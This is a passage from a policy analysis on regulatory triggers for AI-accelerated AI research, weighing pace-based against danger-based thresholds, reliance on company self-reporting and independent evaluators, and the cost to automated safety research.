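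They leave the thresholds open but sketch two kinds. One is based on pace, such as a certain rate of improvement on tests that models haven't yet saturated. The other is based on particular dangers, such as an AI that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, or that designs and makes a biological weapon with cheap equipment. A threshold based on particular dangers largely duplicates separate triggers for cyber offence and biology, and it may be crossed only once the danger has arrived. A threshold based on pace would add to those triggers, because it could be crossed before anyone knew which domain would become dangerous first.

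### Overlap, self-reporting and safety research

One objection to a separate trigger is that AI research is mostly ordinary software work, and that skill in the two correlates closely across models. Some observers see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to a 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A trigger based on programming tests would catch almost every good coding assistant. Measuring the pace of AI development avoids most of this problem, because a coding assistant that doesn't increase that pace wouldn't count, however well it programs.

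But measuring pace makes the regulator more dependent on the companies. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend running AI for their own research. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish such figures but would not require it by law. Voluntary publication is a weak basis for a threshold that depends on these figures, because a company nearing the threshold would have good reason to publish less. Fist and colleagues would also place government staff inside the companies, and Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators. Those evaluators will need the freedom to publish. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't.

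The hardest objection to answer is that a trigger may restrain safety research too. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A limit on automated research would mean losing this kind of help. Anthropic's figures suggest that safety research could lose disproportionately. In one week in July, it received about 6% of the compute for AI research, but about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI. If AI-driven research uses a fifth of the total, halving it across the board would make safety work lose 20% of its compute and other research only about 9%. One week is a small sample, and compute is an imperfect measure of safety work, since some of it depends more on people than on chips.

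Fist and colleagues propose redirecting resources, which would avoid that loss if officials could tell the two kinds of research apart. Often they couldn't, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to verify that a company is using a training method only to make its models safer.
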